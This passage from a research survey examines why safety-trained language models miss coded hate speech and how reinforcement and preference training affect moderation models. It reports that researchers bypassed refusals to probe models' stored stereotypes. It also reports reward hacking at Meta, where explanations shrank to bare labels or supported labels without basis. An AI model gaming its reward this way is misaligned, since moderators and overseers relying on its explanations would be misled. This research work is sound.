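The models are old, and newer training methods can have deeper effects. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference training with a version that presents the examples in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe text throughout the reply. Between the 20th and 100th fragments, its average effect was 9.0 on the study's scale, compared with 3.3 for ordinary training. Shallow alignment therefore results from particular training methods, and developers can reduce it.

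### What models still represent internally

Researchers can use a linear probe to look for information inside a model that does not appear in its output. The probe takes the numbers inside the model as it processes a text, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to make a prediction. If this sum predicts something accurately, the model's internal state contains information about it.

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) tested whether probes could predict the answers that three small open-weight models gave when the researchers bypassed their refusals. These models often refuse questions about stereotypes, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. For the probes, the researchers gave the models only the neutral text "This document describes", followed by the name of the occupation, country or person.

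For Gemma-2-9B, the correlation between prediction and answer was around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some, where 1 is a perfect match. The two smaller models had lower correlations, though many were still around 0.6. The study measured only what the models had absorbed, because many of the questions have no reliable true answer.

Some probes trained on a base model also worked on its instruction-tuned version, which suggests that later training left some of the internal information intact. They worked less well for political figures and made-up names. Shrivastava and Holtzman also asked the tuned models to compare pairs, such as two occupations. For at least two of the properties, the models' rankings had a correlation above 0.7 with the probes' predictions. The models may therefore still use stereotypes they would refuse to state.

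This could matter for insinuation, because a reader often needs to know a stereotype to see whom a post is blaming. A safety-trained model may still encode the stereotype, but it can do so without detecting that a writer is relying on it. A probe can also find information that the model does not use when it labels a post.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that as a model writes a harmful reply, its internal state becomes easier to distinguish from its state when writing a harmless one. Researchers can detect this difference much better by inserting the markers that normally open the model's turn than by using the words of the reply itself. A model can therefore continue writing a harmful text even when its internal state indicates that the text is harmful. The study concerns text that becomes plainly harmful, and an insinuation may never produce such a strong signal.

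### Covert prejudice after human feedback

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found that training could remove open prejudice from a model's answers but leave a less visible kind in place. They gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the writers were like, without mentioning race. In half of their design, the texts in each pair had the same meaning, so only the dialect differed.

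They also asked the models directly about African Americans and compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback. The table shows how favourable the models' chosen adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the model judged | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named directly | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Writers of African American English, race not mentioned | −1.15 | −1.03 |

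The answers about the named group became much more positive, but the small change in the answers about dialect could be due to chance. The prejudice also affected decisions in hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models studied chose conviction 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% of the time when it was in standard English.

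Hofmann and colleagues blame the training data. People know about overt racism and train models to avoid it, but common human-feedback datasets have no examples that teach a model to treat dialects equally. Their explanation fits the surface-cue account and the idea that training changes replies more than understanding equally well. GPT-3.5 may also differ from GPT-3 in ways other than human feedback.

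Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University have since extended this work to ten open-weight models. They used 260 sets of sentences, each set expressing the same meaning in four varieties of English, and asked the models to judge the writers as tenants, neighbours and roommates. Earlier comparisons could not easily separate racial identity from the prestige of a dialect (Dalhousie News, *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, 2026), so Abdullah and Orji added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which differ in prestige. They found that models can associate the dialects with different stereotypes.

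Interviewed by Smith (2026) in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah says that this bias appears in the probabilities a model gives to words such as "reliable", not in the text it produces. Ordinary tests of a model's replies would therefore miss it.

Later training is unlikely to be the only source of such problems. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) finds that gaps in how well models handle different dialects build up at every stage, from splitting text into fragments, through pretraining and later training, to everyday use. However, the paper measures gaps in performance, not prejudice.

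All these dialect studies examine how a model judges a writer. Recognising a writer's prejudice against someone else, as a moderator must, is a different skill. The studies make it plausible that training on overt prejudice would also fail to help a model detect covert prejudice in moderation, but they did not test this.

### Training models not to censor political argument

Developers also train models to be fair to opposing political views. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states that the company wants Claude to treat such views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. According to Fortune (2025), Claude's standing instructions are to use neutral terms, avoid unsolicited political opinions, and be able to describe a position in a way its supporters would accept.

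On Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. SoftHateBench includes none of these models, so we cannot tell whether the more even-handed ones miss more soft hate speech.

Such training could affect detection because soft hate speech takes the form of political argument. A model that has learned to take arguments for restricting immigration seriously might also interpret an insinuation about immigrants charitably. If so, it should miss hostility most often on disputed political subjects and justify its verdict by calling the text an opinion.

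Some results are what we would expect from models trained to protect political speech. SoftHateBench's hardest subjects were politics and socio-economic class. In Wang and Song's audit, Hy4 passed the sentence "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country", which HateCheck labels as hateful, because it took the sentence as legitimate comment on immigration policy. But there is no evidence here that Hy4's developer trained it to protect political speech. The model could have learned the distinction between policy comment and hate speech from ordinary text.

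Training for balanced conversation cannot explain why guard models, which are built to label text rather than discuss politics, also miss most insinuations, though their policies may exempt political opinion too. The supplied-premise experiment also suggests that Qwen3-4B did not simply classify the opinions as acceptable, although it may have defaulted to a harmless reading when the premise was missing.

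Even if there is a trade-off, developers are unlikely to want moderators to miss soft hate speech. OpenAI's Model Spec lists content moderation as a legitimate use, and Anthropic's aim of even-handedness concerns how Claude discusses politics with users. If training for fair discussion makes a model a more lenient moderator, that is more likely a side effect than a goal.

### What developers test

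Developers' published safety tests mostly examine the model's own replies, so developers may not notice that a model is poor at detecting coded hate. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the share of replies that stay within the company's safety rules. A model can score well by answering hateful requests safely, even if it cannot recognise a coded post.

OpenAI tests whether GPT-6 Astra notices harmful intent that a user never states, using conversations in which the danger usually becomes clear only from the whole exchange. The model improved on every test set, which suggests that safety training can extend beyond explicit requests. However, the sets cover self-harm and violence, and the card's account of these tests describes no equivalent for hate speech. A long conversation also gives a model more clues than a single post.

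The card's tests of requests that combine text and images do include hate. GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the difference was not statistically significant. These tests also score the model's reply. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests and adds fewer judgmental caveats than its predecessors, so the company is also working to reduce overreaction.

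Anthropic takes a similar approach in a system card for Claude, which has sections on harmful and harmless requests, political even-handedness, election integrity, and a question-answering test for social bias. None of the section headings refers to detecting coded hate speech. The tests of harmful requests may include hateful ones, and either company may run detection tests that it does not publish. But a model could improve its published scores without getting better at labelling insinuations, unless the developer also rewarded correct moderation labels.

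### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could compare the explanations by testing an open-weight model before and after safety training. They would need insinuations and harmless arguments that cover the same subjects and refer to groups in the same way. They could then record how the model classifies each text and train a probe on its internal states to tell the two kinds apart.

- If the model has learned only surface cues, neither its verdicts nor the probe should separate the texts well, because the words are so similar.
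- If safety training changed replies more than recognition, the probe should separate the texts much better than the verdicts do.
- If the model is protecting political argument, it should miss insinuations mainly on disputed political subjects and catch equally veiled hostility elsewhere. These misses should also become more common after training for even-handedness.

The probe would need testing on topics and groups absent from its own training data. Otherwise it could learn which topics tend to be hateful in the dataset, and its success would be weak evidence that the model had encoded the insinuations.

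## What does reinforcement learning for moderation teach a model?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to label content correctly with far fewer labelled examples than ordinary fine-tuning needs. But if the reward depends only on the label, the model gets no credit for working out why a post is hateful, and it learns nothing from a post it gets wrong on every attempt. Researchers at Meta got better results when they also graded the reasoning. They do not name the tasks they used, so it is unclear whether any involved coded hate speech.

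### Rewarding replies and rewarding labels

Reinforcement learning for moderation rewards a model for labelling other people's text correctly, whereas safety alignment mostly rewards it for how it answers its user. A model can have extensive safety alignment without any reinforcement learning for moderation.

Su and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5-mini as having "RL-based moderation objectives" (RL is reinforcement learning). They cite no source for this, and the developers' publications mostly concern the models' replies. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that DeepSeek-V3, the version before V3.1, went through reinforcement learning to improve its abilities in various domains. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, this training also aligned the model with human preferences. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) adds that the model provided feedback for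 its own alignment by judging answers to open-ended questions, with several votes per answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the GPT-5 reasoning models, including the mini version, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. GPT-5's safety training focuses on whether the model's own output is safe, and its hate tests check that the model does not comply with requests for hateful content. Either company may have trained its model to label posts and not disclosed it. But these descriptions give no reason to treat the two models' misses on SoftHateBench as a failure of reinforcement learning for moderation.

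OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* says the company used reinforcement learning to train a separate internal tool, Safety Reasoner, on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching correct human judgments. The open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard models follow the same approach. The larger one reached 46.3% accuracy on an OpenAI test involving several policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

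OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the gpt-oss-safeguard models as fine-tuned versions of GPT-OSS. Su and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B but not its safeguard counterpart. Running both on SoftHateBench with the same policy would show whether training a model to label content helps it catch insinuations.

### How group-relative policy optimisation works

Most of the moderation studies described here use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It trains a model by comparing several of its responses to the same input:

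1. The model receives a post and a policy, and writes a group of responses. Each response contains some reasoning and a label.
2. A scoring rule gives each response a reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average to calculate an "advantage".
4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of each update keeps the model from changing too abruptly.

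The formula for the advantage is:

advantage of a response = (its reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory.

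The advantage applies to the whole response, so when the label earns a high reward, training also reinforces the reasoning before it, even if that reasoning was unsound.

### Eight attempts at one coded post

Suppose a model labels a coded hateful post eight times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 for "hateful" and 0 for "harmless". If only one attempt is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each wrong one gets about −0.38. The table shows how the advantages change with the number of right answers.

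| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the post. A single success has a large effect because its reward is well above the average.

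The formula suggests that accuracy-only training would help most with coded hate speech that a model sometimes labels correctly, and least with codes that it never recognises. This is inferred from the formula, not from an experiment. If a model has a 1% chance of labelling a post correctly, all eight attempts will fail 92% of the time. With 64 attempts, all will fail about 53% of the time. The model could still improve on such a post by learning from similar posts that it labels correctly more often.

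A model may also reach the right label for the wrong reason. It might label the petition against "dual citizens" hateful because it misread the phrase as an attack on immigrants. That attempt would receive the same +2.65 reward as one that recognised the allusion to Jews, so training would reinforce the misreading.

### What happened under an accuracy-only reward at Meta

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, used GRPO to train open-weight Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who tested requests containing dog whistles. In three tasks based on real data from Meta's products, the models had to decide whether content broke a policy. The tasks are labelled only Task1, Task2 and Task3, and one example involves comparing two profile pictures, which has little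 in common with interpreting an insinuation.

When the reward depended only on the final label, performance soon stopped improving. The models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some contained little more than "true" or "false". Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. The algorithm may also have contributed, because they changed how it normalised rewards to reduce a length-related bias.

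Paired tests by Chegini and colleagues showed that shorter answers are not necessarily worse. For coded hate speech, though, a shorter explanation could leave out the step in which the model states the hidden meaning.

As their explanations got shorter, the models also appeared more truthful than they were. Liu and colleagues checked the explanations for factual errors using Gemini 2.5 Pro and a specialised hallucination detector, and found fewer as training went on. They attribute the drop mostly to length, since a shorter explanation contains fewer claims that could be wrong. The models increasingly wrote explanations to fit the expected label, and their understanding of the content did not improve.

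Fine-tuning the models on example responses before reinforcement learning kept their reasoning well structured but led to more factual errors. The explanations sounded plausible and supported the label, even when they had no basis in the policy. Without this fine-tuning, the models more often ignored or misread their instructions. In either case, the explanations could mislead a moderator who relied on them to check the labels.

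### More consistent answers

Reinforcement learning made the labels more accurate. On Task2, it raised the share of items that a fine-tuned model got right in a single attempt from 0.72 to 0.82. Liu and colleagues also had the models answer each item 32 times. The share of items for which at least half the answers were right rose from 0.77 to 0.83 with reinforcement learning.

Having the fine-tuned model answer repeatedly thus gave half of the single-attempt gain without reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly made the model more likely to choose correct answers it could already produce.

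The evidence for this is weaker than it would be in mathematics. The baseline for the trained model is how often the earlier model gave at least one right answer in 32 attempts. On a yes-or-no question, a model guessing at random would almost always do that, so a right answer among the 32 does not show that the model understood the item.

If the conclusion also holds for coded hate speech, reinforcement learning would help a model that recognises an insinuation in only some attempts, but would help much less if the model had never encountered the code.

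### Posts that the model always gets wrong

Liu and colleagues also tested which training examples were useful. Qwen3-8B labelled each Task1 example six times. They called an example easy if all six answers were right, hard if all six were wrong, and a disagreement if the answers differed. They then trained the model on different subsets:

| Training examples | Reported number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
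| All | 677 | 0.87 |
| Disagreements and easy examples | 601 | 0.86 |
| Easy examples only | 566 | 0.79 |
| Disagreements only | 61 | 0.88 |

The paper lists 76 hard examples, 61 disagreements and 566 easy ones, which add up to 703, not 677. It also says that removing the hard examples consistently improved performance, but F1 fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.86. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the safest reading is that removing these examples did no clear harm.

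That would follow from the advantage formula if the model kept failing on the hard examples during training. Some of those examples may also have been mislabeled, in which case removing them would help. But dropping every example the model always gets wrong could also remove the coded posts it most needs to learn from. If such posts are rare in the test data too, the overall score would hardly change.

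In *BLM-Guard*, a paper on moderating video advertisements, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and deliberately collect examples that their model gets wrong in all four attempts. Their scoring rule gives half the credit for naming the right kind of risk, even if the model gets the specific violation wrong. When all the responses to an example still earn the same reward, the system skips those responses and continues sampling.

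Partial credit could also help with coded hate speech. Suppose all eight attempts wrongly label a post harmless, but one correctly identifies the group it refers to. A reward for naming the group would give that attempt a positive advantage, so the model could still learn from the post. A reward for correct formatting would also make the attempts' scores differ, but it would only teach the model to format its answers.

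### Savings in labelled data

The strongest argument for reinforcement learning is that it can work with little labelled data. In Liu and colleagues' tests, models trained on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models fine-tuned on tens of thousands. Moderation experts at Meta produce only a few hundred labels a week after months of training, and many labels need several rounds of correction. A method that needs few examples could help a platform respond to a new code before the code goes out of date.

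The 61 disagreements could reduce the cost further, because finding them does not require labels. A platform could run a model several times on unlabelled posts and ask experts to label only the posts where its answers differ. However, a coded post that the model classified as harmless every time would never reach the experts.

Reinforcement learning on few examples still takes a lot of computation and careful setup. On Task1, increasing the number of responses per example from 8 to 64 raised the score from 0.17 to 0.65, but 128 responses gave only 0.55. In another test, processing 1,024 responses per update instead of 128 raised the detection rate from 18% to 81%, at a threshold where 90% of flags were correct. A poor result from one training run may therefore reflect its settings more than the method.

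The trained models also tended to be extremely confident, which made it hard to choose a threshold. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model make a first decision, answer specific questions about the content, and then decide again. On Task3, this "reflection" raised the detection rate from 5% to 59% at the threshold where 90% of flags were correct. Averaging the model's scores over several attempts also helped, but only by 3 to 5 points on Task2.

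### Grading the reasoning as well

To stop the explanations from collapsing, Liu and colleagues combined four rewards with equal weights:

- accuracy, for the right final label
- format, for putting the reasoning and the label in the required structure
- length, for keeping the response within a target range
- reasoning quality, for following the instructions and applying the policy correctly

Another language model or human reviewers graded the reasoning against a list of criteria. The table shows the results on Task1. The baseline reward covers format as well as accuracy.

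| Model and reward | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, accuracy and format | 58% | 43% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, with length added | 61% | 41% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, with length and reasoning added | 71% | 54% | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy and format | 49% | 46% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with length added | 67% | 45% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with length and reasoning added | 69% | 54% | 0.60 |

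Grading the reasoning raised both the detection rate and precision, so the models did not improve simply by flagging more content. Rewarding length alone did not improve Qwen3-8B's F1, which suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered more than its length. But the uncertainty ranges for Qwen3-8B's scores of 0.49 and 0.61 overlap, so the true gain could be much smaller than 0.12.

These scores are also far below the 0.87 that Qwen3-8B reached on Task1 in the experiment with different subsets. The two experiments must have differed in test data or training settings, so their scores are not comparable.

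For coded hate speech, the results of training would depend heavily on who or what grades the reasoning. If the grader is a language model that misses a hidden meaning, it could reward an explanation that misses it too. It might also penalize an explanation for spelling out a stereotype, as the general reward models that Vecchi and colleagues tested often did.

### Hateful memes and rare classes

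*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on memes, where the hateful meaning often depends on how the image and text combine. It used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons before answering. The reward covered the label, the format, and the explanation's length and similarity to a reference explanation.

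The responses again became shorter as the reward rose, especially on a second dataset of Arabic propaganda memes. Penalizing very short reasoning made training more stable. On the hateful memes, macro-F1 was 0.78 after fine-tuning, 0.79 after reinforcement learning and 0.80 after reinforcement learning with the penalty. These differences are small and come from single training runs.

Results on the Arabic dataset show how a reward for correct labels can favour the most common class. The dataset has four classes, and about two-thirds of its test items are "not propaganda". Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning reached 70.9% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for the simplest fine-tuned model. But its macro-F1 was lower (0.33 versus 0.43), so it must have done worse on some of the rarer classes. Coded hate is also rare on most platforms, so a model could get a high accuracy reward while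 missing nearly all of it. Liu and colleagues try to prevent this by giving more weight to rewards for rarer labels.

Kmainasi and colleagues then tried training without human labels. The model labelled each meme several times and was rewarded for answers that matched the majority. This lowered its detection rate for hateful memes from 72.9% to 64.4%. Accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 81.8%, because 59 fewer false alarms nearly offset about 64 more misses.

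This could be particularly harmful for coded hate speech, as the eight-attempt example shows. If the model recognises the hostility in one attempt and misses it in seven, the majority answer is "harmless". The seven wrong attempts would each get an advantage of +0.38 and the right one would get −2.65, so training would teach the model to miss the hostility more consistently.

### Preference training on hateful meanings

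With preference training, a model can learn from a post that it would have mislabelled on every attempt. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer supplies a better and a worse response to the same input, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

*Using LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification* (Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could decide if a term had a hateful meaning in a sentence from Wiktionary. This task is close to recognising a dog whistle, although many of the terms may be openly offensive.

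They used two versions of Llama 3 8B. One had only supervised fine-tuning on example replies, and the other also had preference training with human feedback. They then trained each version with DPO, using the correct and incorrect labels as the two responses. The class sizes and published scores make it possible to estimate the detection and false-positive rates:

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Macro-F1 | Detection rate (estimate) | False-positive rate (estimate) |
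|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.760 | 78–79% | 26% |
| Supervised only, then DPO on hate labels | 0.762 | 76% | 23% |
| With human feedback | 0.640 | 32–37% | 1–5% |
| With human feedback, then DPO on hate labels | 0.689 | 42–47% | 4–8% |

The version trained with human feedback missed far more hateful meanings than the supervised version but raised far fewer false alarms. If its scores for hateful and harmless uses follow bell curves of equal width, it could distinguish those uses about as well as the supervised version, or better. General preference training therefore seems to have made the model more reluctant to answer "hateful" without making it less able to recognise hateful meanings. Kath and colleagues cite a comparison with the opposite result, in which models trained with human feedback flagged too much.

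DPO on the hate labels reversed only part of this reluctance and made almost no difference to the supervised version. On a harder task, predicting how many annotators would find a term hateful, DPO raised macro-F1 only from 0.308 to 0.311 for the version with human feedback and lowered it from 0.271 to 0.240 for the supervised version. Loftus and colleagues compressed the models to save memory and left out answers without a valid label, either of which could have affected the results.

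*SMARTER* had more success with DPO on *Latent Hatred*, perhaps because its training responses included explanations. It trained models to prefer the explanations they had written for correct labels over those for incorrect ones. It trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on 256 examples per class, about 7% of the training data, to classify posts as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither.

The model trained with *SMARTER* reached a macro-F1 of 0.69. The same model trained on all the data without explanations reached 0.62, and GPT-5, with only a prompt, reached 0.51. *SMARTER* needed somewhat more data than this comparison suggests, because its models had first learned from a separate collection of toxic posts with explanations. On the harder task of sorting implicit hate into six categories, training on all the data scored 0.67, compared with 0.60 for *SMARTER*.

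The form of preference training also mattered. An alternative to DPO that marks each response as good or bad by itself, instead of comparing two, lowered Llama's scores on both *Latent Hatred* tasks. *SMARTER* suggests that direct comparison makes it easier to learn the difference between closely related labels.

A language model rated more than 96% of the trained models' explanations as supporting their labels. This doesn't show that the explanations were true, because the training data depended on the models' ability to generate arguments for any label they were given, including wrong ones.
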